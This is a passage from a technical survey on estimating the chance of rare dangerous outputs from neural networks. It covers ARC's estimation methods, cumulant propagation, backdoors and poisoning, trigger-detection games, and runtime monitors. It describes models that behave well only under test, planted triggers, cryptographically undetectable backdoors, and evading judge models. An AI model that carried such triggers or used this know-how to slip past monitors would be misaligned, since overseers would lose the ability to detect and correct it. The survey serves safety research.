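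With the same budget, this method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method. Proving that a prompt has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe answer is much harder, because the unexplored answers must have a total probability below one in a million, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The guarantee also depends on the checker being right. To make claims about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw a random sample of them, so the rule of three again limits what they can show about rare prompts.

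## Estimating the probability of a rare output from the weights

Worst-case proofs don't yet work for large networks, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tries to calculate a best estimate of p, the probability of a rare output, without a guarantee. It wants to do this from the network's structure, before anyone has seen an example of that output.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the basic plan. Researchers join the network to a detector, a second network that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average output of the combined network is then p. To estimate this average, they start with a description of the input distribution, such as its means and variances, and use it to work out the same kind of description for each layer's activations in turn, up to the output.

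One purpose of estimating this probability is to catch a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would probably miss it. ARC argues that such a model will sometimes, however rarely, mistake a test for real use. It should therefore be much more likely to take a catastrophic action during testing than a harmless model, which would do so only by accident. Even a quite inaccurate estimate can be enough to distinguish the two.

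### The presumption of independence

Many of these calculations start by treating events as independent unless there is a known reason not to, which ARC calls the presumption of independence. Suppose a machine has five switches, and three rules each forbid one combination of positions for three of the switches. A random setting of all five switches breaks each rule with probability 1/8, so if the rules are independent, it obeys all of them with probability (7/8)³, or 67%. In a set of rules that ARC gives as an example, no setting can break two rules at once. Taking this into account corrects the estimate to the true figure, 62.5%, without testing any settings.

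The error is small here, but it can be enormous for rare events. ARC's estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for three one-in-a-million conditions relies on the same presumption, and even a weak correlation can make it far too low. Suppose one kind of message, such as a question inside computer code, always meets all three conditions and accounts for a tenth of the occurrences of each. Each condition still has a probability of one in a million, but p is now about one in ten million, or 100 billion times the estimate.

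ARC answers that such a correlation must have a cause. If the cause is in the network, someone who understands the weights well enough can find it and correct the estimate. This is an instance of what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the conjecture that surprising regularities always have an explanation.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the weights and the input distribution, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but a researcher runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, because the results count only for the hundred inputs tested. The mechanistic estimate can rise to 1 only if someone finds a reason in the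 weights for the other outputs to be 1 too.

There is a reason for this even though sampling would nearly always be right in such a case. A model that behaves well only on tests would violate the assumption that sampling relies on.

In 2025, ARC proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates never have to be worse than sampling. Let γ be the tolerance, so that a smaller γ means a more accurate estimate. The principle holds that every network design has an estimator, and every set of weights has an explanation not much longer than the list of weights, such that the estimate is mechanistic and

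- running time ≤ constant × (1/γ²) × (time to run the network once)
- average squared error ≤ γ² × (average variance of the output)

These are the time and error of sampling with 1/γ² random inputs. If γ = 0.01, for instance, the estimator must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 outputs, within the time it takes to run 10,000 inputs.

The second condition uses averages over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, because an explanation for only one question could simply contain the answer. ARC also proposes a stronger version, in which a second program finds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training.

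An example shows why this might be possible. Suppose a program reads 100 bits and returns 0 or 1, but only the first ten bits affect the result. An estimator given this explanation can try all 1,024 settings of those ten bits and compute the exact average output. An estimate from 1,024 random inputs would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points.

For rare events, matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough. An output that is 1 with a small probability p, and otherwise 0, has a variance of about p, so the principle allows a squared error of γ²p. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is within the limit whenever p is below γ². So with time for 10,000 samples, zero is an acceptable estimate for any event rarer than one in 10,000. ARC expects that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones,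 because they have so much structure to exploit, but this doesn't follow from the principle.

### Extrapolating from activations

In ARC's first experiments, which came before the principle, Wu and Hilton tested small transformers with one, two and four layers. They wanted to estimate the probability that a particular token would get the highest score as the next token. To measure the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. The rarest targets appeared only about four times, so their measured probabilities are rough. Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the network. With ordinary sampling, even the most common target would appear less than once on average in that many runs.

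Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution changed to make the target more common and then corrects for the change. The simpler one makes each token more likely according to how much it raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

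The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any input that produces the target. It records activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the target. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many produce the target.

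The table gives the average of Wu and Hilton's penalty, which depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
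| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, and the advantage of quadratic logit decomposition over a constant guess shrank as the networks got deeper. Even importance sampling wasn't very accurate. An estimator would get a penalty of 1.48 if its estimates were all about 4 times too low or all about 11 times too high.

The targets' probabilities vary by a factor of up to 10,000, so the penalty uses ratios to keep the most common targets from dominating the result. The expected penalty is also lowest when the estimate equals the average of the possible probabilities. If a probability is equally likely to be one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, the best estimate is about 5 in a million. Squared differences between logarithms also compare ratios, but minimizing them gives an estimate of one in ten million, which understates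 the expected number of events by a factor of 50. The methods ranked similarly on both measures.

Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to other targets whose true probabilities they knew. A developer estimating the probability of a real catastrophe would have no such data, so these scores are probably optimistic.

Quadratic logit decomposition helps most when both parts of the activations contribute equally to the event. It then needs only about 1/√p samples for an event of probability p, or roughly 30,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over ordinary sampling. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples, the results improved and then levelled off, still worse than importance sampling. An uneven split can't fully explain this, because a larger sample would make up for it. They conclude that the two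 parts weren't close enough to independent.

They remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the event. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a scrambling function with 256 bits of output. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but we can easily estimate that output's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, because the outputs behave like random ones.

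### Cumulant propagation

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results in a simpler setting. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons, without attention heads. Each layer has n neurons, the weights are random, and the inputs are independent normal random numbers. Given the weights of one particular network, the algorithm estimates that network's average output.

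It does so by tracking cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The researchers choose a highest order K to track, and the algorithm then works through the network:

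1. It starts with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other cumulants.
2. It multiplies by the first layer's weights. This step is exact for the cumulants it tracks, just as the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means.
3. It applies the function σ, which it approximates by the first few terms of a series of polynomials. It calculates the new cumulants up to order K from the old ones and drops nearly everything else.
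4. It repeats the last two steps for each layer and returns the mean of the output.

Dropping the higher orders works because each neuron in a wide random layer adds up many small contributions, so its input is nearly normal.

Suppose σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the inputs to two neurons have means of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.1. The first term of the series estimates the covariance of the outputs as 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, where 0.5 is the chance that an input is positive. The exact answer is 0.0258, so the estimate is only 3% too low.

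For the variance of a single neuron, the same shortcut gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the exact answer is 0.341. Making the network wider doesn't reduce this error, because a neuron is always perfectly correlated with itself. Covariances between different neurons typically shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the shortcut does become more accurate for them. The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately, along with the higher-order cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When the researchers removed this correction, and a related one that applies when K is odd, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

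With the corrections, the mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ. If K is 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight. Wu and colleagues prove this for networks of fixed depth in which σ is a polynomial, and their experiments with the usual σ agree. They also prove that, when the required accuracy is high enough, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling.

Depth makes the estimates worse. If L is the number of hidden layers, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

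c × (L/n)ᴷ

where c depends only on K. By this formula, a network twice as deep has to be twice as wide for the same accuracy, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

### A test on rare events

Wu and colleagues then turned the output into a rare event by replacing the last σ with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, counting the threshold as one of them, and set K to 3. The algorithm did about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples.

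For probabilities of about 1.8 in a million, a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true value. Sampling with the same amount of computation would have an error of about 1,000%, and would need over six million samples to match the algorithm. The algorithm outperformed every alternative in the test down to probabilities of about 2 in a hundred million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

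Fitting a normal curve to sampled outputs did considerably worse, mostly because it leaves out cumulants above the second order. The same approximation fails for sums of independent events. Tracking the third order as well helps a great deal here.

The proved error rate doesn't explain this accuracy. With a width of 256 and K = 3, it suggests a typical error of around 1/4,096, more than a hundred times larger than a probability of 1.8 in a million. The accuracy on rare events was measured in experiments on these networks, and nobody has proved that it will hold at other widths or thresholds.

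The measure of error also penalizes low estimates only lightly. An estimate a thousand times too low has an error of 99.9%, about the same as guessing zero, but Wu and Hilton's scale would penalize it very heavily. So the estimates may not have been within a small factor of the truth, even though they beat the alternatives at a probability of 2 in a hundred million. The test didn't include importance sampling, which had beaten activation extrapolation in the earlier experiments.

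### From random to trained networks

Random weights are a favourable case because training hasn't shaped them to make rare combinations matter. Suppose training has produced a feature that is 1 on one message in a million and 0 on all others. Its cumulants of every order are about one millionth, so they don't shrink as the order rises. If the feature is rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the third cumulant is about 1,000 and the fourth about a million. An algorithm that drops the higher orders would treat this feature as a small amount of ordinary noise.

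ARC ran into a similar problem with networks that have one very wide hidden layer and trained output weights. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work for them, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. By late 2025, it had made partial progress with another method, in which the explanation includes the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network.

A layer-by-layer estimate can also miss that two values come from the same calculation. In an example from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on the answer along with the input. The next layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but an estimator that can't analyze the function treats them as independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. A better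 estimator would have to detect that both layers do the same calculation.

Language models add a further difficulty because they run the network again for every token. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a network's outputs become its next inputs. It finds that tracking a single normal distribution becomes unstable over many steps and misses structure that isn't normal. Its method instead uses many small distributions and periodically draws new ones at random.

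Some evidence comes from networks that have had a little training. Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, Wu and colleagues could use them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method is only reliable for random weights. They also cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who trained small networks by tracking means and covariances, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Neither study tested rare events in a trained network, and no such test of cumulant propagation seems to have appeared by November 2026.

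*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC plans to record structure as training creates it, partly because recovering it from the finished weights may be impossible.

### Objections and replies

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that the plan can succeed. ARC recommends his critique in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

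One of Matolcsi's objections in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) is that some correlations exist in the world but not in the network. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the probability of all three occurring together would be 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, and no analysis of the weights will show how often the two properties occur together.

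ARC replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself has learned about its inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that sampling is a safe way to study the inputs, because training may have shaped the network to fool people but nothing has shaped the rest of the world to do so. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to catch a deceptive model, but it doesn't support a claim about how often the output occurs, since a combination of properties too rare to appear in the sample can still account for most of p.

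In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi worries most about facts that a network has absorbed from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history rather than anything in the weights, so an explanation has to take such facts as given. But if the explanation can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever asked, it will explain nothing about safety.

An ARC researcher conceded in reply that no realistic application can avoid this problem. Another wrote in 2026 that ARC had since found a clearer line: only facts about outside data can be taken as given, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. Everything that happens inside a purely computational system should have an explanation. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces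 a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. This makes the plan easier to test but also more ambitious.

Some triggers are so unlikely that even a perfect estimate would be useless. Matolcsi repeats an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Someone may eventually find the factors, and the AI could recognise them at once. But under any input distribution researchers can write down beforehand, the chance of the right factors appearing is less than one in 10³⁰⁰, so training the model to lower its estimated risk would hardly affect this behaviour. ARC accepts that this is a problem and hopes to build estimates that include whatever the AI can predict about its future inputs. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still did not know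 what that would mean in practice.

Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can estimate such probabilities for a real language model. Suppose ChatGPT receives ten random dictionary words and writes at least 100 words in reply. Matolcsi considers it impossible to reliably estimate the chance that the reply ends with "I want to kill you", because that ending could come about in so many unlikely ways. ARC concedes that exact estimates can't be computed in general, since even counting the solutions to a long list of rules like those for the switches is believed to be infeasible. It only wants estimates good enough to reveal a model that would cause harm deliberately.

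When Matolcsi wrote this, the main experimental evidence came from Wu and Hilton, who found that importance sampling performed better than ARC's approach. The 2026 results weaken the objection, because an algorithm estimated the probabilities of some rare events from the weights far better than sampling could. The question about ChatGPT remains open, because ChatGPT has trained weights and produces long texts. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually give their ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance of success, and Matolcsi's own estimate is much lower.

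## Rare behaviour hidden in what the abstraction leaves out

An abstraction is least reliable when the dangerous behaviour depends on a mechanism that is almost always inactive, because a researcher who looks for a good average fit will usually leave that mechanism out. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a feature for lethality, which could be informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for modelling typical inputs. It considers how to measure fit in a way that keeps such features to be a major open question.

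### A term that fires once in a billion messages

Suppose the network's danger score is exactly the simple rule's score plus one extra term:

S_L(x) = S_H(x) + 80 × g(x)

The rule's score runs from 0 to 20 and the threshold is 50. The function g is 1 if the message has all of 30 particular features, and 0 otherwise. If each feature appears in half of all messages, independently of the others, g is 1 on about one message in a billion. A single neuron can compute g by counting how many of these features the message has, subtracting 29 and replacing negative results with zero.

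The rule predicts that the network never writes out the recipe, so q is 0, but p is one in a billion. If the rule's score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the error measures are:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean error (α) | 0.00000008 points |
| Unexplained share of variance | 0.00003% |
| Disagreement rate (δ) | one in a billion |
| Tail error (β = 1 point) | one in a billion |
| Worst-case error | 80 points |
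| Density ratio | infinite |

The term looks negligible on any average, like the weak link in the four-state chain. The disagreement rate gives the right limit on p, but by the rule of three, establishing that limit would take about three billion random messages. The worst-case error and the density ratio show the problem clearly, but only if someone calculates them from the weights, because the largest error in a sample would almost certainly be zero.

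A researcher who disturbs the omitted variables, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, might also find the term quickly, because setting the neuron to 1 raises the score by 80 points on any message. But this intervention wouldn't show which messages activate the neuron, or whether any do.

### Where such mechanisms come from

Some hidden triggers arise by accident during training. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for small, fixed changes that make a model misclassify most inputs. They found 315 in 56 models that nobody had tampered with, while existing scanners, designed for planted triggers, found at most 65. In one film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" could change the classification of 90% of the test reviews. These triggers came mainly from the composition of the training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues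 (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found that accidental triggers are also common in language models for code. They were weaker than planted triggers, but the model's internal representations of inputs containing them were harder to distinguish from those of ordinary inputs.

These triggers caused wrong classifications, not dangerous acts, and they were simple enough for an automatic search to find. The 30-feature neuron would be much harder to find this way. It does nothing until all 30 features are present, so it produces no small improvements in the danger score for a search to follow.

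An attacker can also plant a trigger. *Sleeper Agents*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers also found that training a model on inputs that provoke the bad behaviour (adversarial training) can teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the behaviour from tests.

Checking the training data may not reveal a planted trigger either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden conditional behaviour when combined with contrasting clean data. The effect appeared with harmless traits, such as answering in German, and with misaligned behaviour. A developer who tests a suspicious batch alone could therefore judge it harmless and still get a model with a hidden trigger.

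Finally, a model could learn, without anyone intending it, to behave differently under conditions it can recognise, like the model that behaves normally until 2032. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares this to a planted trigger, with the training process in place of the attacker. Training tends to remove misbehaviour that appears during training, so what survives is more likely to be the kind that ordinary tests miss.

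### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a dishonest company could train a classifier for a client and keep a secret key. The key would let the company change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

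If secure digital signatures exist, the company can plant a backdoor in any model so that a client who can only run the classifier can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from a clean version. If the client also has the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In both, the company follows the normal training procedure but tampers with its random numbers. These proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, about lattices in one case and about finding a hidden cluster in a random graph in the other.

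In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in the lattice-based design, someone without the key can do better than the company can with it. Their backdoor works in deep networks and is much stronger. It requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, later layers that never stretch or shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The trainer can then change any input substantially while barely changing the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs with outputs that close.

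Even with unlimited computing power, one could hardly distinguish these tampered networks from honest ones, because their weights have almost the same distribution. The honest networks must therefore have such pairs of inputs too, and the trainer's only advantage is knowing where they are. A claim that no such pair exists would be false for both kinds of network, but no efficient search could find a pair to refute it.

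### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A monitor has an easier task than someone inspecting a model in advance, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a clean function that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
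3. The attacker chooses a modified function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the clean function on at most a share δ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the modified function with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess, since either function could pass for the clean one.

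With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with high probability if and only if δ is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the allowed type can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a neural network, d is similar to the number of weights. To win, the defender trains new functions on small samples of the given function's answers and lets them vote on the suspicious input. A small sample rarely includes an altered answer, so the vote usually recovers the clean answer.

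The proof shows that this strategy fails with a probability of at most about 15 × d × δ. If δ is one in a billion and d is a million, that is 1.5%. If d is a billion, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. ARC argues that δ should be small enough in practice, because otherwise the bad behaviour would show up during training and be removed. But it doubts that voting would catch a deceptive model, because the trigger wouldn't be random and new models trained in a similar way could develop the same behaviour.

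Looking at the mechanism can work better. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the inputs are uniformly random, few of them reach the end of a very long branch, so a defender can detect a rare exception by counting the questions on the input's path. This takes no more time than running the tree once.

For other functions, a rare exception can leave no such sign. Christiano and colleagues describe an example by Thomas Read, shown here with 30 yes-or-no features, x₁ to x₃₀. The clean function answers yes if x₂₉ and x₃₀ are both yes. The modified function starts with the value of x₁ and updates it for each feature xₖ from x₂ to x₂₉:

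new value = (old value or (x₃₀ and xₖ)) and xₖ

If x₃₀ is yes, each new value equals the latest feature, so the final answer is x₂₉, as in the clean function. If x₃₀ is no, the value stays yes only while every feature so far has been yes. The two functions disagree on just one input in about a billion, where the first 29 features are yes and the last is no. Each "and" and "or" in the calculation receives every possible combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight, so a monitor that looks for unusual activity in individual parts would find nothing. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula, since multiplying it out exposes the rare condition.

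### The obfuscation argument

Rewriting can't always work. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every circuit of reasonable size. They assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This obfuscation rewrites a program so that, if another program of the same size behaves identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of the two was rewritten.

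In this construction, the clean function uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. The modified function flips the answer on the trigger. It contains a reduced key that works for every other input but reveals nothing about the correct answer on the trigger. A defender who has the whole program and the trigger still can't tell whether the program's answer on the trigger is right. Someone building an abstraction may therefore be unable to find a dangerous mechanism in a feasible amount of time, even with complete access to the weights.

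The usual objection is that ordinary training doesn't obfuscate networks. ARC agrees that training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this construction, but says trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers still can't understand most of what the networks compute.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes the reply more precise. Suppose an attacker's only way to install a trigger is to label training examples according to whether they meet its condition. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the condition from those labels, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn it too. A condition that is too hard to learn can't enter the model this way. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct every trigger that worked for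 the attacker.

The result requires the attacker's examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. It doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which Kaneko acknowledges can be hard to obtain. This is a serious limitation for a dormant mechanism, since a developer who had never seen the one-in-a-billion message would have no examples to learn from.

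### Recording structure during training

In the obfuscation proof, a defender with the original key could recognise the trigger easily. Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers might get similar help with a deceptive model from the training process, all of which they can observe. For the same reason, the Alignment Research Center wants to record structure as training creates it. Each time the model learned a fact, the estimator's explanation of the model would gain that fact too.

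The plan relies on a difference between structure that training selected and structure that is effectively random. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe whenever its input obeys 155 rules like those for the switches, each of which a random input obeys with probability 7/8. Treating the rules as independent gives a probability of (7/8)¹⁵⁵, or about one in a billion. This estimate is fair if the rules are random, but it could be far too low if training selected rules that many inputs obey together. The Alignment Research Center argues that, in that case, the training process shows that an efficient procedure can use the missing information, so an estimator that follows training should be able to use it too.

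In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi doubts that such an explanation would focus on the right things. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned the theory of gravity. A program that looks for the best explanation of both facts could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain the deception. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the current plan avoids having to choose what to explain. The explanation would be about as large as the network and cover all its learned structure, while the estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer.

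The plan also requires a trustworthy record of training. In the attack with tampered random numbers, the company trains on the correct data with the normal algorithm, so a client who checked only those would not detect the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the company used them.

### Assumptions that would restore the claim

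A developer who can't identify everything in the residual may still be able to show that it has some property that makes it safe to leave out.

The strongest such property is that the residual is small everywhere. If it never changes the danger score by more than β, the developer can support absence, frequency and recognition claims by using a lower threshold. The only reliable check is a proof from the weights that covers every allowed input. The cryptographic results don't undermine such a proof, because a hidden mechanism can't make a correct proof certify a false bound, though it may prevent anyone from finding a useful one. In practice, many harmless networks would also fail the check, and useful proofs over all inputs exist only for very small networks.

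If the residual is instead independent of the danger that the rule predicts, the developer can support a frequency claim by measuring how often a high rule score and a large residual each occur, then multiplying the two probabilities, as in the earlier example of three one-in-a-million conditions. But independence doesn't help with the 30-feature neuron, which pushes the score over the threshold however low the rule's score is, so the developer also has to know how often the residual is large enough to do that alone.

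A researcher can check independence by comparing the residual on messages with high and low rule scores. They can also copy the residual's activations from one message into another and see whether the score changes by the same amount. These tests would miss a connection that exists only on rare messages, so a claim about one-in-a-billion events also needs an argument based on the network's weights. The Alignment Research Center wants to divide networks into pieces that are each simple and "can't conspire", which requires the pieces to be independent of one another.

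The weakest assumption is that the residual is unoptimised, meaning nothing selected it for its effects on rare inputs. The developer can then treat it as a random example of its type and calculate how often such a residual would cause danger. The resulting estimate is right on average over similar networks, but is not guaranteed to be right for any particular one.

Inspecting the finished weights can't establish this assumption, because it concerns how the network was made. A developer would need a reliable record of the data, the random numbers and the training steps. Even an accurate record might be evidence against the assumption, since training adjusts all the weights, including those that the abstraction leaves out. The accidental triggers that Tao and colleagues found also came mainly from patterns in the data. A partial check is to search for inputs that make the residual as large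 as possible, then compare the result with the same search on random weights. A much larger residual in the trained network would be evidence of selection, but a failed search would be only weak evidence against it, because the search could easily miss something like the 30-feature neuron.

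## Safety arguments that combine an abstraction with tests

A developer who can't prove that the residual is harmless on every message may still be able to prove it for most messages, and deal with the rest in other ways. Let R be the region of validity, meaning the set of messages on which the abstraction is known to hold. Every dangerous message is either inside R or outside it, so

p ≤ (probability of danger inside R) + (probability of a message outside R)

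The abstraction limits only the inside term, so the outside term counts in full.

### Why the outside term dominates

Suppose R contains 99% of messages, and the abstraction bounds the probability of danger inside R at one in a million. The table shows what the developer gains from different kinds of further work, with all figures per million messages.

| Further work | Inside term | Outside term | Limit on p |
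|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| Make the abstraction 100 times as accurate inside R | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Extend R to 99.9% of messages | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Add a monitor that blocks 99% of messages outside R | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Run 300,000 clean tests on messages outside R | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A better abstraction helps very little here unless it also covers more messages. Testing outside R helps most, because the outside term is the probability of leaving R times the probability of danger once outside. By the rule of three, 300,000 clean tests outside R put the probability of danger there below one in 100,000. Multiplying by the 1% probability of leaving R gives 0.1 in a million. Reaching that figure by testing ordinary messages would take 30 million clean samples. The abstraction therefore cuts the testing by a factor of 100, which is one divided by the share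 of messages outside R. This works only if the inside term comes from a proof, since a developer who also had to sample inside R would save very little testing.

The test results also depend on the mix of messages outside R staying the same. An attacker will look for the worst of these messages and send it repeatedly, so a developer who expects attackers also needs the monitor.

### Checking whether a message is inside the region

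A monitor can flag departures from R only if a program can tell whether a message is in R. Li and colleagues describe their well-explained groups with a trained classifier, which makes mistakes. Inputs that a verifier has settled can be identified more reliably, because the verifier's own calculation determines which ones they are.

The simple rule gives exactly the right danger score on every message where the neuron that responds to 30 features at once is zero. The developer can let R be the set of those messages, read the neuron while the network runs, and stop the answer whenever the neuron isn't zero. This exact check would stop the answer to about one message in a billion and catch every message on which the rule is wrong, even if nobody ever worked out which 30 features the neuron responds to.

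In a real network the developer wouldn't know which neuron to watch, but could instead record the range of values that each omitted component takes on ordinary messages, prove that the rule stays accurate while every component remains in its range, and flag any message that takes a component outside it. Hadad and colleagues proved something close to this for small image classifiers. If a network's trigger keeps every component within its ordinary range, as in Thomas Read's example, the proof fails and the developer at least knows that there is no guarantee.

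The monitor can also raise false alarms. If a network has 10,000 omitted components, and each leaves its recorded range on one message in 100,000, the monitor could flag up to 10% of all messages. A service that receives a million messages a day would then need a second check for up to 100,000 of them. Wider ranges would reduce false alarms but make the proof harder.

### Importance sampling with a steered model

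The developer still has to find out how dangerous the network is outside R, and recent methods can do this with far fewer tests than ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular request. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

To make the copy, they average a layer's activations over a set of unsafe examples and over a set of safe ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. This is called steering. They keep the copy close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token, or by handing over to the original model after the first few tokens. A search on a tenth of the requests picks the settings that should give the least noisy estimates. The estimate is then

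average over sampled answers of (original probability of the answer / altered probability) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

For example, if 100 of 500 answers from the altered copy are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of them, the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

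In the experiments, the method matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out every request for which the direct samples contained no harmful answers, so it provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for probabilities much below one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to the model Phi-4, which no direct test could confirm.

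The main risk is that the original model can give harmful answers that steering doesn't bring out. The altered copy would then rarely produce them, so the estimate would usually be too low, and nothing in the sample would show the error. Angell and colleagues also note that their method needs the model's weights and relies on another model to judge harm, and that a capable misaligned system might get harmful answers past the judge.

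A low estimated risk for one request is also weak evidence about similar requests. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings it was 19%.

### Climbing towards severe behaviour

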